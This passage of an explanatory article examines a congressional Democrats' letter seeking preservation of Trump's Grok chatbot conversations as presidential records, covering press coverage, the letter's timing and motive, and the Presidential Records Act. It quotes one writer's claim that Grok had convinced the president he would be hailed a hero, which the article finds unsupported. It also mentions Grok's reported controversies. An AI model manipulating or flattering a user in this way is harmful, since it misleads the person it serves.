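Kimmins asked Musk for comment, but coverage of the letter includes no reply from him or Grok's operator. It also includes no response from Republican lawmakers, archivists, historians or records lawyers, though any of them may have commented elsewhere. Historians and former U.S. archivists have defended the Act in the lawsuit over OLC's opinion, but their support for the law doesn't settle how it applies to chatbots. Specialists have so far done little to test Raskin and Garcia's reading in public.

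### How the press framed the claim

Politico's story on the letter focused mainly on influence and the election. Political Wire's *Democrats Want Trump’s Conversations with Grok* (2026) quotes the opening sentence of Politico's story, which describes an inquiry into whether Musk's AI assistant helped shape White House policy and "a preview of what's to come" if Democrats won the House. Cortellessa also called the demand a preview.

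The trade press paid more attention to the legal question. *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) has a more cautious headline than the letter's own wording, and Tech Times UK wrote that the exchanges "may qualify" as official records. That caution is reasonable as a judgment of the Grok session, but it understates the letter's position.

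Wilkins treats Grok's influence as established. He writes that the chatbot "had evidently convinced the president" that people would hail him as a hero, and describes a "weeks-long mind meld" before the attack. TIME's account of a single meeting does not support either statement.

Some coverage of the earlier dispute over White House records got the Act wrong. Good Morning America's *Senate Democrats press White House* reported that former Presidents have up to 12 years to turn over their records. The 12-year limit concerns public access, not custody. A reader relying on that report might think Trump could lawfully keep the Grok log until 2041.

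### The letter's timing and motive

A skeptic could fairly call the letter campaign material. Raskin and Garcia signed it six days before the midterm elections, when neither could compel an answer. In their press release, House Oversight Democrats bolded the most inflammatory passage, which includes the phrase "Hitler-friendly chatbot with a predilection for child pornography". The passage refers to real controversies but doesn't show that Grok behaved that way in the Oval Office in December 2025.

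Such letters are also common. The law firm Covington's *Advice for Responding to Minority Preservation Letters* (2026) notes that House Republicans, then in the minority, reportedly sent more than 500 requests for information and documents before the 2022 midterms. They were preparing for investigations they expected to run after winning the House. Raskin and Garcia's letter fits this pattern, and the briefing it demanded would have helped new committee chairs prepare.

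The delay is harder to explain if the main aim was to save the log. Raskin and Garcia wrote 27 days after TIME published its account, which used up nearly all of the 30 days that a deleted Grok chat might survive. A short preservation notice on 2 October would have protected the log better than the long letter they sent at the end of the month.

Garcia's record is some evidence that the election was not his only interest. His retention requests to X and Truth Social came a year before the midterms. The Office of Congressman Suhas Subramanyam describes them as part of an investigation into unauthorized messaging platforms, an issue closely related to official chats on private accounts.

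Even if Raskin and Garcia wanted only votes, their motive would not affect whether the prompts are presidential records, because the definition in section 2201 does not depend on why someone later demands their preservation. Trump's question about Maduro either was or was not a presidential record when he asked it, ten months before the letter.
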